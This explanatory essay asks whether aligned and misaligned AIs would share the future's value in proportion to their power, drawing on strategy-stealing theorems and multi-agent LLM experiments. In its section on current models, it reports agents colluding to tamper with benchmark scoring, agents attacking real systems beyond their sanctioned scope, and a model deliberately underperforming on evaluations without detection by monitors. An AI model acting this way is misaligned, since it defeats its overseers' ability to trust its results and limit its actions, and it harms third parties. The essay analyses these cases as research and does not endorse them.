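# Does a mixed population of aligned and misaligned AIs split value proportionally?

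## What a proportional split would mean

An AI is aligned if it acts on human values and misaligned if its goals conflict with them. Many companies are building AI at the same time, so the result could be a mixed population, in which some powerful AIs share human values and others don't, rather than the single, enormously powerful system that much of the writing on AI risk is about. One common guess is that each side would shape the future in proportion to its power, so that a tenth of the power would bring a tenth of the value. Another is that one side would end up with nearly everything.

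In a thought experiment by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, every new artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has a ten percent chance of being aligned. By AGI they mean a system that plans strategically and seeks power, and they assume that any AGI that survives will eventually improve itself into a superintelligence, far more capable than any human. If a single AGI defeats all the others, it has a ten percent chance of being on humanity's side, whereas if a large population of AGIs goes on competing and coordinating, about ten percent of them will almost certainly be on humanity's side.

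If each AGI independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the aligned fraction is more likely to be near 10 percent in a larger population. A population of ten has a 35 percent chance of containing no aligned AGI. In a population of a thousand, the aligned fraction has at least a 95 percent chance of being between 8 and 12 percent. These figures depend heavily on independence, and a thousand copies of one model are closer to a single draw than to a thousand.

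Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population of AGIs to a single one. They think a minority of aligned AGIs could still be enough to protect people, and that even if most AGIs are misaligned, humanity might get by through coalitions, as small states do. Their main worry is a long, pointless war among the AGIs in which humans are civilian casualties. They concede that if such a war were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AGI.

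### Three outcomes

The aligned faction consists of the AIs that act on human values, and the misaligned faction consists of the AIs whose goals conflict with those values. The misaligned faction may be one bloc or many. If the aligned faction starts with a tenth of the power, then under a proportional split it decides how to use a tenth of the long-run resources, and the misaligned AIs decide how to use the rest. Under winner-take-all, one faction gets nearly everything.

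A proportional split is easy to confuse with a lottery whose odds are proportional. If one faction will take everything, and each faction's chance of winning equals its share of the power, then an aligned faction with a tenth of the power gets a tenth of the value on average over many such lotteries. But the value is never divided. History runs only once, so the aligned faction will end up with either all of it or none.

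The lone winner in the thought experiment is a lottery of this kind only because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein in effect pick the winner at random from the population. They mention elsewhere that aligned systems may be slightly less capable because of their extra constraints, an effect called the "alignment tax". Aligned AIs would then win less than one time in ten, and the outcome would no longer be proportional even on average. The split would also be disproportionate if a faction with 60 percent of the power beat its rival every time, because the rival would get nothing despite holding the other 40 percent.

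### Power, influence and value

The thought experiment also describes the population by number of AIs, and a tenth of the AIs might hold much more or much less than a tenth of the power. So it helps to distinguish three quantities.

A faction's power share is the fraction of usable resources (computing, industry, weapons, money, and allies) that it controls at the start. Its influence share is the fraction of long-run resources whose use it ends up deciding. This definition applies to whatever arrangement the factions reach, even if they don't each own a separate part of the universe. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) expects that powerful agents would more likely trade, bargain, and care about what the others do with their parts.

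The split is measured in shares rather than amounts because growth could make everyone richer while one side loses influence. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* quotes Christiano as saying that AI probably raises people's absolute wealth, but that people also care about their fraction of influence over the future.

The last quantity is the value share, the fraction of the best achievable outcome, judged by human values, that comes about. *No easy eutopia* uses the same measure to set the threshold for a "mostly-great" future at half the value of a best feasible one. The essay's title refers to the view that most futures fall far below this threshold, including ones that would look fantastically advanced to people today. If that is right, a faction could have a lot of influence but produce little value with it. Wei Dai, commenting under Christiano's post, complained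 that people conflate the claim that humans can win a fair share of influence with the claim that a fair share of influence leads to a good outcome.

For a tenth of the power to become a tenth of the value, a faction with a tenth of the resources needs about a one-in-ten chance of winning if it comes to a fight. The factions then have to divide the value according to those odds. Both sides usually lose something by fighting, so they have a reason to agree on shares beforehand, and what each could expect from the fight is the natural starting point for negotiation.

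Next, the division has to last, even though the factions may grow at different speeds and one may later be strong enough to break the deal. In a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, Beren Millidge described a gloomier possibility. AIs can copy themselves very fast, and they might compete so hard for resources that all of them drift into pure power-seeking, whatever values they started with. Neither faction would then keep a meaningful share. If the division does last, the aligned faction still has to turn its tenth of the resources into a tenth of the value.

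Small shortfalls compound across these four steps. If each step lost a fifth of what went into it, a 10 percent share of power would become about a 4 percent share of value. Errors can also favour humanity, and a failure at one step does not always undo the others. If factions fight until one wins, for example, they skip the division, but the lottery remains.

### A sure tenth against a one-in-ten chance

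A guaranteed tenth of the resources and a ten percent chance of all of them come to the same amount on average, so which is better depends on how value grows with resources.

If someone values resources linearly, each further unit is worth as much as the last, so two flourishing planets are exactly twice as good as one. With diminishing returns, each further unit is worth less. If value grows with the square root of resources, for example, doubling the value takes four times the resources. Returns could also increase, since the best things may need almost all the resources at once, and a small share may achieve very little. Squaring the share gives a curve of that shape. The table assigns a value of 1 to having all the resources and 0 to having none.

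| How value grows with resources | Value of a certain tenth | Value of a ten percent chance of everything | Certain share that is worth as much as that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Square root (diminishing returns) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Squared (increasing returns) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 32% |

The lottery is worth 0.10 on every row because it pays out either everything or nothing, and all the curves have the same values at those two points. The curves differ in between, where a proportional split falls. With square-root value, a guaranteed hundredth of the universe is as good as a one-in-ten chance at the whole of it. With squared value, the aligned faction should prefer that one-in-ten chance to a guaranteed quarter.

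This also shows what the preference for a large population of AGIs rests on. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are mostly asking whether humanity survives and keeps some power, and survival is close to an extreme case of diminishing returns. If a tenth of the AIs is enough to protect people, a certain tenth gets nearly all of what they are measuring, against a ten percent chance of it from the lone winner. If the critical mass is a fifth, a certain tenth gets none of it, and the gamble looks better. Something similar holds for anyone who thinks that futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless, with little in between. For them the value curve is a cliff, and it matters enormously which side of the cliff a given share falls on. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines three justifications for that all-or-nothing picture and finds each of them inadequate. (Forethought is a research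 group that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

With linear value, the split and the lottery are worth the same on average and differ only in spread. A toy model in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* illustrates this, though its powerholders are people rather than AIs. A few of them, the "bodhisattvas", want to fill the universe with flourishing beings, and a few "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. Nobody else much cares what happens to distant galaxies. The value of the future is B/(R + B), where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. Once there are enough powerholders that they are likely to include at least one bodhisattva or rival, adding more makes the result less variable but doesn't change the average. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the average is a half.

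The bodhisattvas hold about a ten-thousandth of the power but get half the value, because hardly anyone competes with them for what they want. So even with linear value, a party's share of the value can be far out of proportion to its share of the power, depending on what the other parties want.

The curves so far describe what a share is worth by human values. Each faction also has its own curve, which determines whether it would rather split or gamble. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a case with the United States and China. Without a deal, each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000. If both care about the order of magnitude of what they control (a logarithmic curve, with steeply diminishing returns), the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, a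 fiftieth of what the deal provides. With linear returns, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, very slightly more than the deal.

A misaligned AI with linear returns would be hard to bargain with for the same reason. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) points out that if such an AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, it won't cooperate for less than half the universe. An AI with diminishing returns would settle for much less.

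### Who expects what

Christiano is the best-known defender of something like proportionality. He imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the resources and humans control 99 percent, and suggests that one might hope for at least 99 percent of the universe's resources to go to things humans like. His reason, roughly, is that the larger group can copy any method the smaller one uses to gain influence. He makes the claim "in expectation", so it allows for a lottery with the right odds as well as a split. He writes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people learn to build smart AIs without learning to align them, which would leave humans with no aligned AIs to copy with.

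The central idea on the winner-take-all side is "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for a lead in technology and other advantages big enough for complete world domination. Bostrom's argument, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, depends on timing. Suppose it takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with nine months of slow progress to a crossover point and only three months for the rest. A project with a six-month lead would finish while its nearest rival was still three months short of the crossover, so a modest lead in time would become an overwhelming lead in capability. Humans with such a lead might hold back from using it, since people are wary of staking all they have on a coin flip to double it. But Bostrom argues, in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, that much of what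 restrains humans in that position wouldn't apply to an artificial system.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, and a good part of their disagreement is about speed. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) covered the chapter on decisive strategic advantage for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. In the discussion, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to such an advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are somewhere between the two camps. They would like many AIs to survive, but their model of how long attack and defence take makes a single winner fairly likely when only two AIs compete.

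### Degrees of alignment

Real AIs would probably be mixtures of aligned and misaligned, not purely one or the other as this discussion has assumed so far. An AI could care about most of what people care about and also want something its developers never intended. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers it quite plausible that such unintended wants will take few resources to satisfy, and its main candidate is a desire for high scores from whatever grades the AI's work. If so, such an AI could get its scores and leave nearly all the resources to human purposes, and counting it as misaligned would be misleading.

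An AI's conduct is a poor guide to whether it is aligned. A misaligned AI might work diligently for wages and spend them on its own projects. It would still count as misaligned, because what matters for the long run is how it uses the resources it controls. Classifying AIs also raises the question of whose values count, since people disagree and two AIs that each faithfully serve a different person may want quite different futures.

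How much human values get from a partly aligned AI depends on the returns to each of its goals as well as their weights, so an AI that is 60 percent aligned can't generally be counted as 60 percent of an ally. Suppose an AI gives human values a weight of 0.6 and some alien goal a weight of 0.4, and can divide the universe between them however it likes. If both goals have linear returns, every unit of resources does more good by the AI's lights when it goes to the heavier goal, so human values get everything. If the weights were swapped, human values would get nothing, so a winner-take-all outcome can occur even within a single mind. If both goals have square-root returns, the AI with the original weights splits the universe and gives human values about 69 percent.

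## Whether aligned and misaligned AIs would exist side by side

Value can be split between aligned and misaligned AIs only if both kinds exist at the same time, and they might not. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AIs would probably be so similar that all of them would be aligned to about the same degree. In that case, the powerful AIs would be either all aligned or all misaligned.

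### The argument from similarity

Hubinger's argument is mostly about cost. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can afford to run a great many copies. Adapting a copy to a new job is also much cheaper than training another model from scratch. Most other organisations would rather license the model than compete with it. A government that refused to depend on a rival state's AI might build its own, but it would probably copy the method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers would then use the first advanced AI to help build its successors, which would tend to inherit its alignment or misalignment. Smaller and more reckless groups could eventually build an equivalent of that first system, but by then the best AIs would be far more advanced.

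The AIs could all be equally aligned even if many organisations ran them and progress took many years. Hubinger also expected AIs this similar to cooperate easily with each other, and some recent evidence suggests that large groups of agents can cooperate. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were being tested on. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this resulted in a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents at one company acted as a bloc, though a shared task could explain that as well as shared values could.

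If Hubinger is right, whether the AIs are aligned is settled before any factions compete. The odds that they are aligned depend on how reliable the standard training method is, not on how much power each faction holds.

The chance of a mixed population depends on the number of independent lineages. A lineage is one model and everything copied or developed from it. The table shows the chance that at least one lineage is aligned and at least one is misaligned.

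| Independent lineages | If each has a 10% chance of being aligned | If each has a 50% chance of being aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 18% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 94% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.8% |

Real lineages wouldn't be fully independent, since developers read the same research and hire each other's staff. If the alignment of two lineages had a correlation of 0.8, the 18 percent in the second row would drop to under 4 percent. So a handful of competing developers is enough to make a mixed population likely, but only if their successes and failures at alignment are mostly independent.

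### Objections

The most direct objection is that similar algorithms can still produce differently aligned AIs, because developers fine-tune their models (train them further on narrower data) very differently for different jobs. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough to do all the jobs, fine-tuning mostly determines which one it does, and he didn't expect that to change its ultimate goals. This seems reasonable for ordinary commercial fine-tuning. It's less convincing when someone retrains a model carelessly or deliberately tries to change its goals, because the argument about cost doesn't imply that such retraining is difficult.

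Alignment could also vary over time. As long as nobody knows how to align an advanced AI, people have a reason to keep trying new methods, and if the first systems misbehave, developers can change how they train the next ones. Aligned and misaligned AIs would then coexist while the older models stayed in use. Hubinger doubted this because he expected many organisations to copy others' approaches even after those had shown safety problems. One of his critics agreed that AIs would end up about equally aligned, but for the more optimistic reason that people would put in the effort to align all of them.

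Researchers also disagree about whether misaligned AIs would resemble each other, which affects whether they would form one bloc or many. If failed training leaves an AI with a more or less random goal, two failed runs could produce AIs with nothing in common. Hubinger thought the failures would be more systematic. Training tends to favour goals that are simple and quick to compute, so separate runs might arrive at similar substitutes for what the developers wanted. But even exact copies could conflict if each wanted resources for itself.

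Military history gives the argument some support. Rival powers usually have similar fighter planes, and armies with very different equipment have mostly met when two societies first came into contact, as when European armies colonised distant lands. But the comparison also shows a weakness in the argument, because both sides in the Second World War flew similar aircraft for opposite purposes. Similar engineering is therefore compatible with completely different aims, at least when the machine's owner supplies the aim.

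### How much current models differ

Recent models behave quite differently from each other. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, discovered that some agents in a cybersecurity test had attacked real people and organisations. AISI had run the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

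Since the 19 actions came from only 10 runs, a few bad runs could account for much of the gap between models. The test conditions were also unusual. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI wasn't yet sure when the agents had understood that their actions were real.

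Models from the same company also differ widely. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the newer model of that name, reports a rate of 0 percent for that model. If AIs reliably inherited their alignment from their predecessors, the gap would probably be smaller.

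The zero probably overstates the improvement, though. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a consultancy's review, notes that AISI still saw Astra take out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases, including simulated attacks on software supply chains, even when the instructions made the scope explicit. It also reports that under adversarial testing, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught by monitors built to detect this. A model that can do that is hard to classify as aligned or misaligned.

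The differences between models can disappear when the misconduct is more serious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed case of sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help.

Models also differ in how they interpret an instruction to be good. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested strategies that three models wrote for a game in which players can contribute to a common fund or keep their money. The researchers asked for selfish strategies in some prompts and altruistic, prosocial or similar ones in others, then ran each strategy against every possible sequence of moves by the other players. The prosocial strategies from Claude Haiku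 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini contributed 68 and 67 percent of the time, compared with only 39 percent for those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

These results are evidence against the strong claim that AIs built by similar methods will be about equally aligned, at least if alignment means how they behave. They don't establish that any two of these models have different long-run goals, since a model that attacks a stranger's server to finish its assignment may just be far too persistent. The differences are also matters of degree, so today's models seem to vary in trustworthiness rather than fall into two factions.

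### Overturning a convention

Researchers have studied mixed populations more directly by putting cooperative and adversarial agents in the same group. In nearly all of these experiments, the adversaries are ordinary models instructed to act adversarially, or just scripts. The experiments can still test whether a minority's influence grows in proportion to its size.

The best-known experiment is in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Pairs of agents, all running on the same language model, had to choose a name from a list without communicating. Each agent gained 100 points if the two names matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and could see the results of its last few rounds. Groups of 24 agents soon settled on a single name without anyone telling them to. The researchers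 then took groups whose members had all agreed on one of two names and added committed agents, which always used the other name.

Below a certain number, the committed agents had very little effect, and the group stayed in a mixed state in which the committed agents kept using their own name. Above that number, the whole group switched. Influence therefore jumped at a threshold, which varied widely between models. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct it could be as low as 2 percent, which is a single agent in the group of 48 used for that model. For Llama-2-70b-Chat it could be as high as 67 percent, which is a majority of the group. A well-known experiment with people put the threshold at about 25 percent.

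The threshold also depends on which name the group starts with, because populations develop a preference for some names over others, even when no agent starts with one. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the threshold for every pair in a set of eight words, using four other models and a mathematical approximation of very large populations. With one DeepSeek model, 3 percent of the population could move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63 percent. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and no number of committed agents could reverse them. A minority too small to win directly could sometimes win in two steps, by first moving the group to a third word that was easier to dislodge. But fewer than 10 percent of the two-step routes needed less total commitment than the direct one.

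In both studies any agent could meet any other, so all had the same reach. Passaro and colleagues instead simulated 10,000 agents on networks where some had many more connections than others, using decision rules that earlier researchers had extracted from four language models. On the most unequal network, the median threshold was 16 percent when the committed agents were in random positions, 3 percent when they were in the best-connected positions, and 35 percent when they were in the worst-connected ones.

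These three numbers are closer when measured by share of connections instead of share of agents. The best-connected 2.5 percent of agents had about 55 connections each, against an average of under 9, so together they had about 16 percent of all connections. The worst-connected 35 percent had just over four each, or about 17 percent of the total. In the median case, then, the committed agents won once they had about a sixth of the connections, whether they were 2.5 percent of the agents or 35 percent. This is a rough calculation, and the thresholds varied a lot between models and words. But it suggests that a small minority's influence looks outsized partly because it is compared with the minority's share of agents instead of its share of power.

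Influence still jumps at a threshold after that correction, but the rules of the game make a winner-take-all outcome likely. Agents earn points only for matching, so they have every reason to settle on one name, and a name can't be divided. They also don't care which name wins. The game is a fair model of things AIs would have to share, such as a communication standard or perhaps a legal system. It is a much weaker model of computing power or land, where each side can keep its own part and has a strong reason not to give it up.

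Such simulations may also be unreliable. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) repeats warnings that language models are inconsistent and biased when they act out social situations. The very wide range of thresholds fits those warnings, since a simulated society that switches its convention because of one stubborn member in 48, or without any, isn't a very stable model.

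### Blocking a decision

When a group has to reach a decision, a minority of adversaries mostly gains the power to prevent one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. The discussion ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The researchers combined eight honest agents with one to four adversaries (a ninth to a third of the group) and ran each combination 25 times.

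Even one adversary made agreement collapse. Usually the group ran out of time, and the adversaries rarely got it to settle on an improper answer. The voting rule helps explain why. With four adversaries in a group of twelve, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop, so a single hesitant one could keep the discussion going. The adversaries had a veto, which gave them far more than a proportional share of influence over whether the group reached a decision, but they had almost no say over which answer it chose.

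Even without adversaries, the honest agents often failed to agree. Groups of four to sixteen agents reached a proper agreement in only 42 percent of 600 such runs. For the better of the two models, mentioning in the instructions that adversaries might be present reduced the success rate from 75 to 59 percent, so suspicion makes agreement less likely even when there are no adversaries.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports a more gradual pattern. In a similar game with 15 honest agents, the chance of agreement fell steadily as the number of adversaries rose. A classical theorem guarantees that some procedure for reaching agreement exists as long as fewer than a third of the participants are adversaries, which here allows up to seven. The agents often failed to reach agreement even when there were far fewer.

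The failures nearly disappeared when the researchers added a simple rule. If there were n adversaries, the rule discarded the n highest and n lowest numbers before each honest agent saw the proposals, and agreement rose to about 100 percent. The rule still worked when the researchers overestimated the number of adversaries. These adversaries were crude, since they pushed towards the extremes, and cleverer ones could have made proposals inside the normal range. The same number of adversaries can evidently have a lot of influence or almost none, depending on the group's procedure. But someone must be able to impose that procedure on everyone, which is easy in a simulation and would be much harder among rival powers.

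### Sharing a resource

Experiments with a shared resource come closest to the competition that matters here, because the agents can gain at each other's expense. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) puts four agents in charge of a resource such as a fishery, which recovers between rounds if nobody takes too much. One of the four is set up to be uncooperative, for example by overfishing while sounding polite or by threatening the others.

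With four cooperative agents running on GPT-5-mini, the resource lasted all 12 rounds and each agent collected 120 units. When one of the four was uncooperative, the resource lasted six rounds on average and the agents collected an average of 55 units. With GPT-4.1-mini, the same change reduced the average from 120 units to 48. In both cases, making a quarter of the agents uncooperative destroyed more than half of the value. The study's other models are a weaker comparison because most of them managed the resource badly even when all the agents were cooperating.

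The uncooperative agent probably ended up worse off too. The study's measure of how unequally the agents shared the catch implies that, for GPT-5-mini, the most successful agent took at most about 45 percent of it. That is roughly 99 units, less than the 120 it could have had by cooperating. The outcomes in which influence adds up to 100 percent don't describe this very well, because competing for shares reduced the total catch.

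A group of only four agents can't show whether the damage grows smoothly or jumps. Willis and colleagues tested every mixture of selfish and prosocial strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In their game, contributions to a common fund are doubled and split equally among all players. With the Claude and GPT models, total welfare collapsed when the prosocial fraction fell to around 40 percent, apparently because many of the prosocial strategies contribute only if enough others do. If prosocial players always contributed and selfish players never did, welfare would fall in a straight line as the selfish fraction rose. With the Gemini model, welfare stayed fairly high even when every strategy was selfish.

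In a second game, the group avoids a disaster only if at least half of the players contribute, so a threshold is expected. In the third game, which involved a shared resource, group size mattered more. Gemini's strategies did well in every mixture of four players, but in groups of 64 they achieved only half of the possible welfare, even when all of them were prosocial. Altruism also sometimes failed in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), where agents told to be altruistic harvested so little that they starved.

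Fish and points are poor substitutes for the resources that powerful AIs would compete over. An agent that wins a round in these games can't use its winnings to build more copies of itself, buy weapons or shut its rivals down. It also can't move to a fishery of its own, which is roughly what a peaceful division would allow. The experiments therefore leave out both the main way one agent could take everything and the main way to avoid a fight.

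Willis and colleagues simulated a population in which the mixture could change. Its 512 users could see how well other people's AI assistants were doing and tended to copy the more successful ones. When the assistants played in groups of four, between 18 and 56 percent of users still had prosocial assistants at the end, depending on the game. In groups of 64, between 9 and 19 percent did, and welfare was at most 23 percent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. The prosocial assistants became less common without anyone attacking them, because users could see that selfish ones earned more. An AI that controlled its own resources wouldn't depend on users in this way, so it could stay prosocial for as long as it had enough resources to cover the losses.

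## The argument that a majority can copy its rivals

Christiano's case for proportionality depends on his argument that a group can copy how a rival gains influence without adopting the rival's goals. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, however, prosocial assistants lost ground because selfish ones earned more, and a prosocial assistant that copied the selfish ones would have stopped being prosocial.

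In his example, misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and the humans divide the other 99 percent among 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. Each group then copies whatever the misaligned AI does to gain influence. The 100 parties now have equal resources and the same strategy, and they differ only in what they will eventually do with the influence they gain. Each should therefore expect 1 percent of the influence, so the human groups together should expect 99 percent.

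The argument relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they need to be able to decide later how to use it. An AI that wants paperclips can start building paperclip factories straight away. Copying that step would leave humans with factories they have little use for, so they need to copy the earlier part of the plan, in which the AI earns money and buys computers.

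The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about board games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

Copying is easiest when the strategy is to gather resources. An aligned AI can run the same business as a misaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. Christiano admits that other strategies are harder to copy. People who prefer to work with those who share their values do better when there are many of them, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the reverse. A parliament with obscure rules might favour one set of values in a way that other groups can't imitate, and those groups would then need the option of setting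 up a different parliament.

He also thinks the factions are competing over a nearly fixed total, because what anyone can achieve in the long run depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can influence yet. Expanding into space sooner would bring a few more of those stars within reach, but today's decisions change the date by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. So unless today's decisions cause extinction, they mostly affect how much weight each faction's preferences get.

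Christiano treats the assumption only as an approximation, but it gives him a modest target for alignment research. An aligned AI only has to be as good at gaining influence for its users as misaligned AIs are at gaining influence. He also doubts that a large majority would have to rely on copying, since it could stop a minority from doing something harmful.

### The theorem behind it

The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, who proved it for a class of simple games. In these games, every player chooses an action from the same list and receives a share of some total. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, which makes the games "unit-sum". The games are also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same.

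The shares can also depend on a fact that nobody knows yet. Taylor imagined a sun that would turn either green or blue in ten years, with some solar panels suited to green light and others to blue. An AI that can't predict the colour can still protect its user's share by copying how everyone else invests. If the others spend 60 percent of their panel budget on green panels and 40 percent on blue ones, the AI does the same, and its user generates the same fraction of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns.

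A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, and its policy is the rule, possibly randomized, that they use to choose. Taylor's theorem is that for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, given the policies of the players outside it. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's figure of 99 percent.

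Let n be the number of players and m the number outside the coalition, so that m is at most n/k. The coalition then has enough members to form k − 1 teams of m players each. Each team independently samples its actions from the outsiders' policy, and any players left over can do anything.

Counting the outsiders, there are now k teams of m players, all following the same policy. Because the game is symmetric, each team has the same expected share. Those k shares can't add up to more than 1, so none is larger than 1/k. The outsiders therefore get at most 1/k, and the coalition gets the rest, which is at least (k − 1)/k. These bounds hold whichever way the unknown fact turns out, since the game is symmetric in every case.

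The guarantee depends on how many complete copies of its rivals the majority can make. If it has 90 percent of the players, its rivals have 10 percent, and it can make exactly nine copies. If it has 60 percent, its rivals have 40 percent, so it can make only one copy, with 20 percent of the players left over. The copy is certain to do as well as the rivals, but the leftover players may get nothing, so the majority can be sure of only half the value.

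| Majority's share of the players | Rival-sized teams it can form | Share it can secure |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 1 | 50% |
| 67% | 2 | 67% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 85% | 5 | 83% |
| 90% | 9 | 90% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% |

(The 67 percent row stands for exactly two-thirds.)

### A game that three players out of five can't win

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, found games in which even a cleverer majority can't make use of its spare players. One of his readers helped simplify them to a game with five players.

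Five players each start with a dollar and pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays their dollar into a pot, and those who picked the less popular colour divide the pot equally. Two players team up, and one picks red while the other picks blue. The other three also team up, and they see the pair's picks before they choose.

If all three pick blue, four blue players pay a dollar each to the only red player, who belongs to the pair, so the pair finishes with all five dollars. If two of the three pick blue and one picks red, three blue players pay a dollar each. The two red players, one on each team, get $1.50 each on top of the dollar they started with, so each team finishes with $2.50. The trio's other options are the same with the colours reversed. So the trio can get at most $2.50 of the $5, which means 60 percent of the players secure 50 percent of the money.

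In the trio's best outcome, two of its members copy the pair exactly, and the third loses a dollar that the two pairs in effect share equally. Armstrong generalised the game by using as many colours as there are outsiders. If the minority picks one of each colour, the majority can't do better than the guaranteed figures in the table.

Those figures are worst cases, and a majority will often do better. With seven players and two colours, a coalition of four, or 57 percent of the players, can guarantee itself at least two-thirds of the money by having two members pick each colour.

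In some symmetric games, a bare majority can take nearly everything. In one that Taylor constructed, each player names a number from, say, 1 to 1,000, and the players who named the most popular number divide the whole prize equally. A coalition with more than half of the players secretly picks a number at random, and all its members name it, which guarantees that it is the most popular. Each outsider has a one in a thousand chance of guessing the number, and one who does gets only the same share as each coalition member. On average, the outsiders together get less than a thousandth of the prize, and a wider range of numbers would make their share even smaller.

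The coalition's advantage here depends on secrecy. If the outsiders learn the number, they name it too, and everyone gets an equal share. Keeping a secret among thousands of members is difficult, and a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Copying doesn't have this weakness, because each team only has to coordinate internally as closely as the outsiders do.

### When the aligned faction is the minority

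Christiano's example assumes that humans control 99 percent of the resources. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on Christiano's post that he was a little confused about how the world would get there. His main worry was that people would deploy AIs without having solved alignment, and in that case he expected the unaligned AIs to get most of the resources.

Suppose the aligned faction has a tenth of the power and the misaligned AIs act as a single bloc with the other nine-tenths. The copying argument then works for the misaligned bloc, which can form nine teams, each the size of the aligned faction, and secure at least 90 percent. The aligned faction therefore can't count on more than 10 percent. The theorem doesn't guarantee it even that much, and in a contest like Taylor's number game it would get almost nothing.

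The cap on a minority's share is a little higher for larger minorities. An aligned faction with 40 percent of the power faces a bloc with 60 percent, which can guarantee itself only half the value. In a game like Armstrong's, the aligned faction would get the other half. But it still has no guaranteed minimum, and neither would a faction with 49 percent.

If the misaligned AIs are instead nine rival factions with a tenth of the power each, the aligned faction is one of ten equals. If it copies another faction, it can expect the same share as that faction. If all ten independently follow the same policy, each expects 10 percent. This is the proportional result an aligned minority would hope for, and it only requires that the aligned faction can do what the others do.

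The argument isn't a guarantee, because the nine rivals may not all follow the same policy. Copying one of them ensures only that the aligned faction does as well as that rival, which may do badly. For example, in a game that rewards only players who name a number nobody else has named, the nine rivals might already have taken the only nine numbers. The aligned faction would have to repeat one, and both it and the rival it copied would get nothing.

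The larger danger is that the other nine factions don't stay divided. If all ten play Taylor's number game, any six can form a majority and take about a sixth of the prize each instead of a tenth. Every faction therefore has a reason to join a bloc, and the aligned faction's share depends on whether it gets in. If the six members come together at random, the aligned faction has a 60 percent chance of getting a sixth, which is 10 percent on average, so the outcome is still proportional in expectation. Its expected share rises to about 17 percent if it is sure of a place and falls to almost nothing if the others always exclude it.

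An aligned faction at risk of being excluded from the bloc could offer to join for a smaller share. If it accepted 10 percent of the prize, the other five members would get 18 percent each, compared with about 17 percent under an equal six-way split. Factions that care only about resources should find this attractive, whatever they think of human values.

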